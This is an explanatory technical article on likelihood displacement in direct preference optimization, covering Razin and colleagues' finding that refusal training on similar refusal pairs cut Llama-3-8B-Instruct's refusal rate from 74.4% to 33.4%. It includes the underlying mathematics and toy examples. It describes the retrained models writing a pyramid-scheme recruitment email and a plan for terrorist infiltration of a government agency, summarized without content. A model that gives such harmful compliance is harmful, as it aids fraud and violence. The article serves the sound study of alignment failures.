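# Loss of Refusal Behavior through Likelihood Displacement in Safety Preference Training

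## How preference pairs are used to train refusal

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt, one labeled preferred and the other dispreferred. Developers use DPO to make models more helpful and better at following instructions. Many also use it for safety, so that a model more reliably refuses requests for help with fraud or malware. Likelihood displacement is a side effect in which the preferred responses become less probable even though the training loss falls as intended. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that this side effect can reverse safety training. After DPO on refusal data, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of harmful prompts, down from 74.4%, and Google's smaller Gemma-2B-IT also refused less often.

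### The probability of a whole response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the prompt and the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure draws the next one. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{k} \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

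Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $y_k$ is its $k$-th token and $y_{<k}$ are the tokens before it. If the four tokens of a response have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the probability of the response is their product, 0.324.

The product of token probabilities shrinks quickly as responses get longer, so researchers usually work with natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A 40-token refusal with a log probability of −20 has a probability of about two in a billion, even though its typical token has a probability of about 0.61. Almost any particular long text is improbable, so a model that nearly always refuses a request spreads its probability over many different refusals.

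Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), normally the stage before preference training, adjusts the model's parameters to raise the log probability of each example response that developers supply. The loss, which training minimizes, is the negative of that log probability. A refusal with a log probability of −20 contributes a loss of 20, which training can lower only by making the refusal more probable. Unlike SFT, DPO also needs an example of a bad response for every prompt.

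### The DPO loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method as a replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the older procedure, developers first fit a separate reward model to human comparisons, then train the language model to earn high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The paper uses the fact that this second step has an exact solution, in which the reward of a response equals a constant $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

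They combined this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, in which the chance that one response beats another depends on the difference between their rewards. The prompt-only term cancels in the difference. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute without any reward model:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

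The symbols have the following meanings:

- $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the preferred and the dispreferred response to prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the dataset.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy that normally matches the model as it stood when DPO began.
- $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.
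- $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer chooses, often 0.1. In the original problem it sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the loss it sets how far the two log ratios must separate before the loss becomes small.

The expression inside the sigmoid can be regrouped as $\beta$ times the growth of the margin relative to the reference model, where the margin is the log probability of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one. The loss depends only on this quantity, so it has no term for the absolute probability of the preferred response.

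### Making pairs from harmful prompts

In the pipeline Rafailov and colleagues describe, developers sample two responses to each prompt from the reference model and ask people which is better. Responses are called on-policy if they are sampled from the model about to be trained, and off-policy if they come from an existing dataset or another model.

Most of the labeling for refusal training can be automated. Razin and colleagues took their prompts from *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a collection of unsafe requests in 44 categories. They sampled two responses to each prompt from the model, and a second model labeled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. They always marked a refusal as preferred over a non-refusal. When both responses had the same label, they used PairRM, a reward model that compares responses for general quality, to choose the preferred one.

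This procedure produces two kinds of pairs. In a mixed pair, the preferred response refuses and the dispreferred one complies. In a same-type pair, both refuse or both comply. For example, one same-type pair in the Llama data responds to a request for an email that would draw retired women into a pyramid scheme. Both responses refuse and offer to help with something else. The preferred one declines to write an email encouraging women to join such a scheme, while the dispreferred one declines to help with a pyramid scheme, so the preference between them has little to do with safety.

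Same-type pairs are the normal outcome when a developer samples from a model that already refuses most of the time. Suppose a model refuses a given prompt with probability 0.8. Two independent samples will both refuse 64% of the time and both comply 4% of the time, so only 32% of pairs will be mixed. In practice, a model may refuse some prompts nearly always and others hardly ever, which lowers the share of mixed pairs further.

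Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, sampled three answers to each harmful prompt and kept a pair only if the model had produced both a refusal and an unsafe completion. This excluded most harmful prompts, because the model never complied with them. Of the 58,272 pairs they collected for the open model Apertus, 5,088 came from harmful prompts. The others came from benign prompts and paired a helpful answer with a needless refusal, to keep the model from refusing too much.

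The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a scheme in which a judge model scored several candidate responses for safety from 1 to 5. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one, and the lowest-scoring became the dispreferred one. The developers also discarded pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. The scheme favors large differences in safety, but it could still pair a clear refusal with a clumsy one if no candidate complied.

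A developer can have people write the preferred refusals or prompt the model to generate them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, compared both options for a small chat model at the video company Bilibili. To generate refusals, they told the model to refuse in a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. In the human-written version, the dispreferred response was the fine-tuned model's normal answer, which gives a same-type pair whenever that answer is already a refusal. Li and colleagues chose the self-generated refusals because the human-written ones were improbable under the model, and training toward them made it refuse too often and forget other abilities.

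### How the loss can fall while both responses lose probability

In one example pair, the preferred response starts at a log probability of −20 and the dispreferred one at −22, a margin of 2. Before training, the model and the reference model are identical, so the margin has grown by 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693.

Suppose that after training the preferred response has a log-probability of −40 and the dispreferred one −70. The margin is now 30, an increase of 28. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the input to the sigmoid is 2.8 and the loss is −log σ(2.8), or about 0.059. By the measure that DPO optimizes, the model has learned this pair well, even though the preferred response is about 485 million times less probable than it was before training. Under SFT, the same change would have doubled the loss on that response, from 20 to 40.

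A different run could take the preferred response up to −15 and the dispreferred one down to −45. The margin would again be 30 and the loss 0.059, so neither would distinguish the two runs.

| | Preferred | Dispreferred | Margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −20 | −22 | 2 | 0.693 |
| Both responses fall | −40 | −70 | 30 | 0.059 |
| Preferred rises, dispreferred falls | −15 | −45 | 30 | 0.059 |

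Rafailov and colleagues derived the gradient of the loss, which determines each training update. It combines a push that raises the likelihood of the preferred response with an equally weighted push that lowers the likelihood of the dispreferred one. But both pushes act on the same parameters, and the second can lower the preferred response's likelihood by more than the first raises it. Both also weaken as the margin grows. In the example, their weight drops from 0.5 to about 0.06, so they can do little to bring the preferred response's likelihood back up.

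*Rethinking DPO* (2025) identifies an asymmetry introduced by the logarithm as a reason the dispreferred response can dominate training. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a log probability cannot rise above 0, and a preferred response that starts at a log probability of −20 can add at most 20 to the margin. The dispreferred response can add any amount, because its log probability can fall indefinitely.

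Adding an SFT term to the loss directly penalizes a drop in the preferred response's likelihood. Neuwinger and colleagues trained with an SFT term weighted at 0.2.

### Benign and catastrophic displacement

Razin and colleagues define likelihood displacement as a decrease, from before training to after, in both the loss and the average log probability of the preferred responses in the dataset. The definition also applies to a single pair, and the run that ends at −40 and −70 meets it.

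The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to 1, so if the two responses in a pair lose probability overall, other responses gain it. Displacement is benign if those other responses are as good as the preferred one, for instance because they say the same thing in other words, and catastrophic if they are much worse. For a harmful prompt, the worse response is harmful compliance, which means giving the help requested.

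Researchers already knew about falling likelihoods some months before Razin and colleagues tested the effect on refusals. In April 2024, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues called the decline "well observed" in *From r to Q*. When they trained a model on summaries of Reddit posts, the preferred and rejected responses both lost likelihood while the margin between them grew. In June, *3D-Properties* described preferred responses that gained likelihood early in DPO and later lost it to responses outside the training data.

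### One refusal text and all refusals

The log probabilities in the DPO loss describe how likely the model is to give a particular refusal, word for word. Someone worried about misuse cares about the total probability that the model refuses in any wording, which can rise even when the probability of that particular refusal falls.

Imagine a harmful prompt to which the model gives one stock refusal with probability 0.40, some other refusal with probability 0.20, and a harmful answer with probability 0.40. DPO uses the stock refusal as the preferred response, and its probability drops to 0.10. The lost 0.30 could end up in very different places:

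| | Before training | After benign displacement | After catastrophic displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The preferred refusal, word for word | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All other refusals | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Harmful compliance | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Total probability of refusing | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.20 |

The preferred refusal has the same final probability in both outcomes, yet one model refuses more than four times as often as the other.

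The benign pattern occurred in practice when Razin and colleagues trained on a filtered 5% of their pairs. The log probability of the preferred responses fell by an average of 45.7 for Gemma and 27.7 for Llama, yet both models refused more often, so refusals in other wordings must have become more likely. This may be partly because an update on one text also changes the likelihood of similar texts. In an experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one training step on a single pair raised the likelihood of both the preferred response and a response similar to it in meaning. When the dataset contained many pairs, these effects interacted, and many of the preferred responses became less likely.

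Researchers therefore measure how often a model refuses by sampling responses and classifying them. The refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts for which a sampled response is a refusal, and it estimates the total probability of refusing, averaged over the prompts. Razin and colleagues adopted the procedure of Xie and colleagues, in which the model answers each prompt once and a judge model labels the answer. An answer counts as compliance if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the request, even when it opens with an apology or a warning. Everything else counts as a refusal, including nonsense, so a model too damaged to write a coherent answer would have a high refusal rate.

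The choice of judge matters a lot. Xie and colleagues compared automatic judges with human labels on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect. Their fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral judge scored 81.0, while a simple search for stock refusal phrases scored 37.3. Many other safety studies report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful or adversarial prompts that get a harmful answer.

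## The experiment in which refusal training lowered refusals

Developers often want a model that already refuses many harmful requests to refuse more. Razin and colleagues tested DPO in this situation on two open models that companies had already trained for safety, Gemma-2B-IT (roughly 2 billion parameters) and Llama-3-8B-Instruct (roughly 8 billion). The same situation arises when a developer runs several rounds of DPO and samples new responses before each round, because every round after the first starts from a model that has already had preference training.

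### Prompts and pairs

Razin and colleagues took the prompts from the basic set in SORRY-Bench, which had 450 unsafe requests in the release they used and has 440 in the current one. They planned a comparison run on human-labeled responses, so they dropped 15 prompts that lacked a labeled refusal or a labeled non-refusal. They put 85% of the remaining 435 prompts (about 370) in a training set and 15% (about 65) in a test set.

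Each model generated its own training data, two responses of up to 512 tokens for every prompt. Responses were sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. When both responses in a pair were of the same type, choosing the preferred one at random instead of with the reward model PairRM led to similar results, so the choice of reward model can't have mattered much.

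For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. The starting refusal rate gives a rough idea of what the other pairs contained. Each two-refusal pair contributes two refusals and each mixed pair contributes one, so

$$\text{refusal rate} = \text{share of two-refusal pairs} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{share of mixed pairs}$$

Llama began with a refusal rate of 74.4%. If more than 70% of its pairs were two refusals, then mixed pairs, with one refusal and one harmful answer, made up less than about 9% of the data, or about 33 of 370 prompts. Both responses must have complied in more than a fifth of the pairs. For Gemma, which began at 80.5%, the same calculation puts mixed pairs below 21%. These are estimates, because Razin and colleagues measured the refusal rates at a temperature of 0.7, and a model may refuse slightly more or less often at 1. Still, very few of Llama's pairs were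 mixed, and those are the pairs a developer would most want the model to learn from.

### Training settings

The training was short. With about 370 pairs and 32 pairs per update, one pass over the data takes about 12 updates.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Passes over the training set | 1 |
| Pairs per update | 32 |
| Number of updates | about 12 |
| $\beta$ | 0.1 |
| Optimizer | RMSProp |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
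| Training runs per model | 3 |

RMSProp is a standard optimizer that scales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradient. The learning rate sets the overall step size. To choose it, Razin and colleagues tried five values between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵, with three runs each, and kept the largest one for which training was stable, meaning that the loss ended lower than it began. For both models this was 5 × 10⁻⁶, the second-highest value they tried.

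That learning rate is aggressive. It is 50 times the rate in the paper's other DPO experiments, and the next value up failed the stability test. But the researchers chose it by a rule based only on the training loss, not for its effect on refusals. A developer who tuned a model by watching the loss could easily end up with the same value.

### Refusal rates and log probabilities after training

To measure refusals, Razin and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, which favors more likely tokens more strongly than the setting they used to create the pairs. The main results are averages over three runs on the training prompts.

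| | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate before DPO | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| Refusal rate after DPO | 54.8% | 33.4% |
| Change in mean log probability of preferred responses, DPO | −59.2 ± 5.3 | −48.1 ± 22.1 |
| Change in mean log probability of preferred responses, IPO | −73.4 ± 11.5 | −65.9 ± 18.5 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across the three runs.

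After the refusal training, Llama refused about 124 of the 370 prompts, down from about 275. Its rate of harmful compliance rose from 25.6% to 66.6%, and Gemma's rose from 19.5% to 45.2%.

Chance can't plausibly explain drops this large. Llama's refusal rate fell by 41 percentage points, while the standard error of a 74.4% refusal rate on 370 prompts is about 2.3 points. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on the test prompts, but there were only about 65 of these, so the standard error is five or six points. The test results therefore confirm a large drop but give only a rough estimate of its size.

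The preferred responses became far less probable. For Llama, the mean change in log probability of −48.1 means that a typical response became about 10²¹ times less likely. This change adds up over many tokens, so the change per token is much less extreme. If a 40-token refusal starts at a log probability of −20 and falls by 48.1, the probability of its typical token goes from 0.61 to 0.18. The average also includes the pairs in which both responses complied. Compliant answers are often much longer than refusals, so they may account for a good part of the change.

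The size of this fall poorly predicted how many refusals a model lost. The log probability of preferred responses fell more for Gemma than for Llama, yet Gemma's refusal rate fell by 26 points, compared with 41 for Llama. The Llama runs also varied widely, with a standard deviation almost half the mean change.

### The same experiment with another loss

Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO that gives the margin a target. If $m$ is the growth of the margin relative to the reference model, the IPO loss for one pair is

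$$\left(m - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that the developer sets. Razin and colleagues used 0.01, which makes the target 50. DPO always rewards a larger margin, though less and less as the margin grows, while IPO penalizes growth beyond the target.

Refusal rates fell again with IPO, and the preferred responses lost even more log probability than under DPO. IPO's fixed target removes the incentive to push the dispreferred response down forever, but that didn't limit the damage in this experiment. Like the DPO loss, the IPO loss depends only on the margin, so both responses can fall a long way before the margin reaches 50.

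The comparison is weak evidence about which loss is safer, because Razin and colleagues reused the learning rates they had selected for DPO, and the two losses have very different scales. It does show that the drop in refusals doesn't depend on the exact shape of the DPO loss.

### One request before and after training

For the request for an email that would draw retired women into a pyramid scheme, both responses in Llama's preference pair were refusals. After DPO, the model wrote the email, with a subject line and a warm greeting, and presented the scheme as a community for people who want to look after their health.

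Neither response in the pair contained any part of such an email. For this prompt, the data indicated only that one refusal was slightly better than another, yet the model became less likely to refuse after training. Razin and colleagues compare these pairs with a much smaller experiment, in which training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" made "Yes" more likely.

In a similar example, Gemma refused twice before training to explain how a terrorist organization could infiltrate a government agency, but produced an organized plan after training. Both examples were chosen to illustrate the effect, so they show the kind of answer that replaced a refusal. The refusal rates are the evidence for how often this happened.

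### Possible explanations for the drop

Developers usually expect some trade-off between safety and helpfulness. A model trained for both may refuse less often because the helpfulness data teach it to answer. Razin and colleagues call their result particularly striking because they did not try to keep the models helpful. Every prompt was unsafe, and whenever a pair contained one refusal and one harmful answer, the refusal was the preferred response.

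In pairs where both responses complied, the preferred response was itself a harmful answer. By the estimate above, these made up more than a fifth of Llama's pairs, and they may have taught the model to comply. But refusals also fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two refusals, so the harmful preferred responses can't be the only cause.

The models refused less often on the same prompts they had trained on. The drop therefore cannot be explained by poor generalization either, in which safety training works on the prompts a model has seen but fails on new ones.

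A high learning rate can also damage a model so badly that it stops writing sensible text. But nonsense counts as a refusal, so many of the new answers must have been coherent enough to be useful.

The judge model is also unlikely to have caused the drop, even though it both labeled the training pairs and scored the results. If it mislabeled some type of answer as a refusal, training would favor that type over answers labeled as compliance, and the judge would still count it as a refusal when scoring the results. This error should make the training look more successful than it was.

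The most serious alternative explanation is that almost any further training can weaken a model's refusals. Razin and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which SFT on harmless-looking data did this. If that were all that happened here, training on any data with a large learning rate would have had much the same effect. But the run with an added SFT term used the same pairs and learning rate and did not lower refusals. So the large steps don't cause the problem by themselves, though they may well have made it worse.

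Razin and colleagues favor the remaining explanation, that DPO moved probability away from the preferred refusals and much of it went to harmful answers. The log probabilities support the first part of this explanation, and the sampled answers support the second.

### Limits of the experiment

The most obvious reservation is that the result may depend on the learning rate. Razin and colleagues state that somewhat higher or lower learning rates gave similar results in their other experiments, but they don't say this about the refusal experiment, and they report refusal rates for the original pairs only at 5 × 10⁻⁶. A lower learning rate might have produced a much smaller drop over 12 updates, or the same drop over a longer run. The published results don't show which would happen, and a developer choosing a learning rate would need to know.

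The amount and mix of data were also unusual. The experiment used 12 updates, while one pass over the mostly benign dataset that Neuwinger and colleagues built for Apertus would take about 1,800 at 32 pairs per update. Razin and colleagues deliberately isolated refusal training, which makes their result easier to interpret but their setup less like the full training of a commercial model.

Both were small models from early 2024. Testing two models is enough to show that the effect isn't limited to one company's training, but it provides almost no evidence about how the effect changes with size. Llama lost more refusals than the smaller Gemma, but size may not be the reason, because the models also differ in their earlier training and in the pairs they generated.

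All the training and test prompts came from one benchmark, whose basic requests Xie and colleagues wrote as direct instructions. They also made 20 variations of each prompt, for instance in slang or in another language, and found that such rephrasing can noticeably change whether a model refuses. Razin and colleagues used none of these variations, so their experiment doesn't show whether refusals fell by the same amount for questions, persuasive requests or prompts in other languages.

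SORRY-Bench also combines topics of very different seriousness. Nearly all the models that Xie and colleagues tested on it refused to help with harassment, while most gave legal advice. A single refusal rate counts a lost refusal on either topic equally. Razin and colleagues don't break their results down by topic, so the drop could be concentrated in the milder categories, though the fraud and terrorism examples show that it wasn't confined to them.

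They also report no results on harmless requests, so it is unclear whether the models became more compliant in general or only on requests like those in the training data. A test of ordinary abilities would also have shown how much the training affected the models beyond their refusals.

Razin and colleagues present the experiment as proof that well-intentioned refusal training can backfire, but they "do not claim that this occurs universally". They point out that developers have used direct preference methods successfully, including in the Llama 3 models. One of their two test models came from a family that had already gone through this kind of training without becoming unsafe. They call for work to identify other settings in which refusal training backfires.

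### Later work on the result

The paper first appeared in October 2024, and the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations accepted it as a poster. The code is public, and many academic groups could repeat the experiment, which used four Nvidia H100 processors for the Llama runs and three for the Gemma runs. But as of December 2026, no independent rerun of the SORRY-Bench experiment appears to have been published.

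Later researchers have confirmed that, more generally, preferred responses lose probability under DPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) measured this effect in a Llama model trained on summaries and in a small Qwen model trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. After one pass over the data, a significant portion of the preferred responses had become much less likely, and the declines grew with further training. They were smaller with a modified loss function called SquareDPO. These experiments support the first step in Razin and colleagues' explanation, but they did not involve refusal training, so they can't show whether the lost probability would go to harmful answers.

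*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) discusses the result in connection with a different training objective, DPO combined with an SFT term. The SFT term largely prevented the likelihood of the preferred responses from falling, and the paper does not test whether displacement would appear without it. The 54.8% and 33.4% figures therefore still come only from the original three runs for each model.

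## Why training on two similar answers can raise a third

Most of the pairs in the refusal experiment contained two refusals, so nothing in those pairs favored a harmful answer, yet harmful answers became more likely. To find out how this can happen, Razin and colleagues studied the simplest case, in which DPO trains on one prompt and each answer is a single token.

### One prompt and one-word answers

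Razin and colleagues used the base models OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, which had no instruction or safety training. In each prompt, they asked whether the model would make a given statement. The 1,000 statements came from Persona, a dataset about behavioral traits, and concerned the view that the ends justify the means.

A brief SFT stage taught the models to answer in one word. For statements that expressed the view, the example answer was a random choice from No, Never, Maybe and Perhaps. For the others, it was Yes, Yeah, Sure, Certainly or Absolutely. The researchers then ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt with one pair of words, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷. They repeated this ten times for each pair, choosing the prompt at random each time, and discarded any run in which the loss rose at any step. This ruled out unstable training as the cause of the results.

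When OLMo was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the probability of other tokens, including "Yes", rose. When Llama was trained to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" became more likely in some runs.

These figures are the largest drop between any two steps of training, so they don't compare the start with the end. A drop can follow an earlier rise, and it can reverse later. The researchers also recorded which tokens had gained most since the start of training:

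| Steps of DPO | OLMo, No over Never (8 runs) | Llama, Sure over Yes (5 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes +0.40 in all runs | Sure +0.79 in four runs; Perhaps, Maybe, Never and No +0.11 to +0.34 in one run each |
| 25 | "no" after a space +0.90 in all runs | Sure +0.85 in all runs |
| 100 | "No" after a space +0.44 and "no" after a space +0.40 in all runs | Sure +0.86 in all runs |

The shift toward the opposite meaning was temporary in both models. In OLMo, Yes had gained the most probability by step 5, but by step 25 nearly all the probability was on other spellings of No, which the model treats as separate tokens because they begin with a space. The original No never recovered, but its loss was benign. In Llama, the probability of Sure was on average 0.86 higher after 100 steps than at the start, so its fall to 0.39 must have reversed. The evidence that Llama shifted toward opposite meanings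 is also weak, since each word with an opposite meaning was among the top gainers in only one of five runs.

When the two words were opposites, with Yes preferred over No, the preferred token also lost probability at some point, but in all three models the probability went to other forms of yes. So in these experiments, the preferred token could lose probability whether the two words were similar or opposite, but tokens opposite in meaning to the preferred one gained probability only when the two words were similar.

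The pattern was less regular in two variations. Without the SFT stage, Gemma's probability of answering No fell from 0.46 to 0.36 when No was trained against Never, and Yes gained. But in OLMo and Llama, words with the opposite meaning were not among the main gainers, even though Llama's probability of Sure fell from 0.99 to almost zero. With IPO instead of DPO, OLMo's probability of No fell from 0.88 to 0.01 while Yes and Sure gained, but Gemma's probability of No fell by only 0.03.

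The experiments rule out some simpler explanations. Other researchers had blamed likelihood displacement on competition among the many pairs in a dataset, or on models too small to fit them all. Neither explanation can apply to an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one pair. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues had suggested the SFT stage as a cause, but displacement also occurred without it.

### How the two gradients interact

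A model gives each possible next token a score, which is the inner product of the hidden embedding (the vector it computes from the text so far) and the token's unembedding (a vector attached to that token). An inner product multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, so it is largest when two long vectors point the same way. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

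$$\pi(z \mid x) = \frac{e^{\langle W_z,\, h_x\rangle}}{\sum_{v} e^{\langle W_v,\, h_x\rangle}}$$

Here $h_x$ is the hidden embedding of the prompt, $W_z$ is the unembedding of token $z$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Razin and colleagues analyze training under two simplifications. They replace separate updates with gradient flow, the smooth path that gradient descent follows as the learning rate approaches zero. They also treat each hidden embedding as a parameter that training can move freely. In a real network, the earlier layers compute the hidden embeddings, so changing those layers for one text also changes the embeddings of other texts.

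Under gradient flow on one pair, the log probability of the preferred response changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln \pi(y^+ \mid x) = g\,\Big(\|\nabla \ln \pi(y^+ \mid x)\|^2 - \langle \nabla \ln \pi(y^+ \mid x),\, \nabla \ln \pi(y^- \mid x)\rangle\Big)$$

The factor $g$ is positive and, for DPO, shrinks as the margin grows. Each gradient $\nabla \ln \pi$ is the parameter direction that raises that response's log-probability fastest. The squared length is the effect of pushing the preferred response up, and the inner product is the side effect of pushing the dispreferred one down. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that lowers the dispreferred response also lowers the preferred one. The preferred response loses probability whenever the inner product exceeds the squared length.

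*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) develops the same idea under the name gradient entanglement and extends it to other margin-based losses. The condition holds for any model, but it doesn't show which pairs have aligned gradients or which responses gain probability. Razin and colleagues address both questions by writing the gradients in terms of hidden embeddings and unembeddings.

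### An example with three words

A toy model has a three-word vocabulary and two-dimensional vectors. The hidden embedding of the prompt is (0.173, 0.983), and the unembeddings are (2, 1) for No, (3, −1) for Never and (−2, 1) for Yes. The vectors for No and Never both point to the right, and the vector for Yes points to the left. No, Never and Yes have scores of 1.33, −0.46 and 0.64, which give probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3.

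Now DPO trains this model to prefer No over Never. Two things change at once:

- The hidden embedding moves in the direction of No's unembedding minus Never's, which is (2, 1) − (3, −1) = (−1, 2). This direction points left, toward Yes, because Never lies further to the right than No.
- No's unembedding moves toward the hidden embedding, and Never's moves away from it. The unembedding of Yes stays where it is.

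The table gives the initial rate at which each score changes, leaving out the common factor $g$.

| | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Score change from moving the hidden embedding | 0 | −5 | +4 |
| Score change from moving the unembeddings | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Total score change | +1.00 | −6.00 | +4.00 |
| Change in log probability | −0.20 | −7.19 | +2.80 |

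The last row follows from the one above it. A token's log probability rises only if its score rises faster than the scores do on average, weighted by probability. That average is 0.6 × 1.00 − 0.1 × 6.00 + 0.3 × 4.00, or about 1.20. The score of No rises by only 1.00, so No becomes less likely.

The margin between No and Never grows at a rate of about 7, so the DPO loss falls as intended. But almost all of that growth comes from Never becoming less likely, and the word that gains probability is outside the pair.

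These are only the rates at the first instant. The example is simple enough to follow further, with time measured so that $g$ equals 1:

| Time | No | Never | Yes | DPO loss with $\beta$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.655 |
| 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.004 | 0.45 | 0.552 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | below 0.001 | 0.36 | 0.407 |
| 1.0 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.032 |

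The probability of No falls for a while, then recovers and rises to nearly 1. It recovers because the unembedding of No keeps turning toward the hidden embedding, while that of Yes never moves. The rise and fall of Yes resembles what happened in OLMo between steps 5 and 25. The loss falls throughout, so it can't be used to tell when the model is at its worst. In real training, reaching the later rows would take many more updates than reaching the earlier ones, because $g$ shrinks as the margin grows.

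### The general result for one-token answers

The same calculation works for any vocabulary. Writing $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ for the probabilities of the two tokens in the pair, and $W_+$ and $W_-$ for their unembeddings, Razin and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln \pi^+ = g\Big[m - (1 - \pi^+ + \pi^-)\,\langle W_+, W_-\rangle - \sum_{z \neq y^+,\,y^-} \pi(z \mid x)\,\langle W_z,\, W_+ - W_-\rangle\Big]$$

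The term $m$ is never negative and collects the effects that raise the preferred token. The other two terms can lower it:

- The inner product $\langle W_+, W_-\rangle$ is large when the two unembeddings are long and point the same way. This is the precise sense in which similar answers cause displacement.
- The sum covers every other token. It is large when tokens that are already likely have unembeddings aligned with the difference $W_+ - W_-$.

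In the three-word example, $m$ is 3.50, the similarity of No and Never subtracts 2.50, and the presence of Yes subtracts 1.20, which leaves −0.20. If either subtraction were absent, No would have gained. This is the paper's Theorem 1.

By Theorem 2, among tokens outside the pair, the log probabilities rise fastest for those whose unembeddings have the largest inner product with $W_+ - W_-$. Earlier research found that unembeddings encode aspects of meaning as directions. If that holds here, subtracting the unembedding of "Never" from that of "No" removes much of the negative meaning they share, and the remaining direction may have little to do with saying no.

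To check this, Razin and colleagues split the difference vector for each pair of words into a part parallel to the preferred word's unembedding and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was longer in all six cases. For No and Never, the parallel and perpendicular lengths were 1.62 and 2.26 in OLMo, and 0.16 and 3.14 in Gemma. Gemma's result is close to the three-word example, where the whole difference is perpendicular to No.

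However, a direction at right angles to No isn't the opposite of No, so it could point toward Yes, an unrelated word or no likely word at all. In the three-word example, Yes becomes more likely because the example places its vector in that direction. In a real model, the learned unembeddings determine which words lie there. For example, when Gemma was trained to prefer Yes over No without the SFT stage, "Something" was among the words whose probability rose most.

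Razin and colleagues show that training on a preference pair for one prompt also changes the probabilities of answers to other prompts, by an amount that depends on how similar the prompts' hidden embeddings are. In the Persona data, the inner products between these embeddings were all positive, so a word preferred for one prompt tends to become more likely for the others too. This can make those prompts' own preferred answers less likely, even if no two pairs contradict each other. The refusal experiment used about 370 pairs for related requests, so some of the decline in any one refusal's probability could come from pairs written for other prompts.

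### Longer responses and the CHES score

In a longer response, each token has its own hidden embedding, computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. The model uses the same unembeddings at every position, so an update that makes a token less likely at one position in the dispreferred response also affects every other position with a similar hidden embedding, including some in the preferred response.

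Theorem 3 makes this precise for one pair. In addition to the effects in Theorem 1, the preferred response falls faster the larger this quantity is:

$$\sum_{k}\sum_{k'} \alpha^-_{k,k'}\,\big\langle h_{x,y^+_{<k}},\, h_{x,y^-_{<k'}}\big\rangle \;-\; \sum_{k}\sum_{k'} \alpha^+_{k,k'}\,\big\langle h_{x,y^+_{<k}},\, h_{x,y^+_{<k'}}\big\rangle$$

The first double sum compares each position in the preferred response with each position in the dispreferred one. The second compares the preferred response with itself, because raising the probability of one of its tokens also affects the probabilities at its other positions.

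The coefficients $\alpha$ lie between −2 and 2 and compare the model's prediction errors at the two positions. An error is the difference between the token that comes next and the probabilities the model gave. If the model gave the next token a probability near 1 at either position, the coefficient is close to zero. If it gave too little probability to the same token at both, the coefficient is positive. A negative coefficient reverses the effect, so similar hidden embeddings in the two responses raise the preferred one's probability.

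Razin and colleagues measured these coefficients in three models and two datasets and found that, on average, over 69% were positive. They then simplified the expression by setting every coefficient to 1. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score:

$$\text{CHES}_x(y^+, y^-) = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h_{x,y^+_{<k}},\; \sum_{k'} h_{x,y^-_{<k'}} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k} h_{x,y^+_{<k}} \Big\|^2$$

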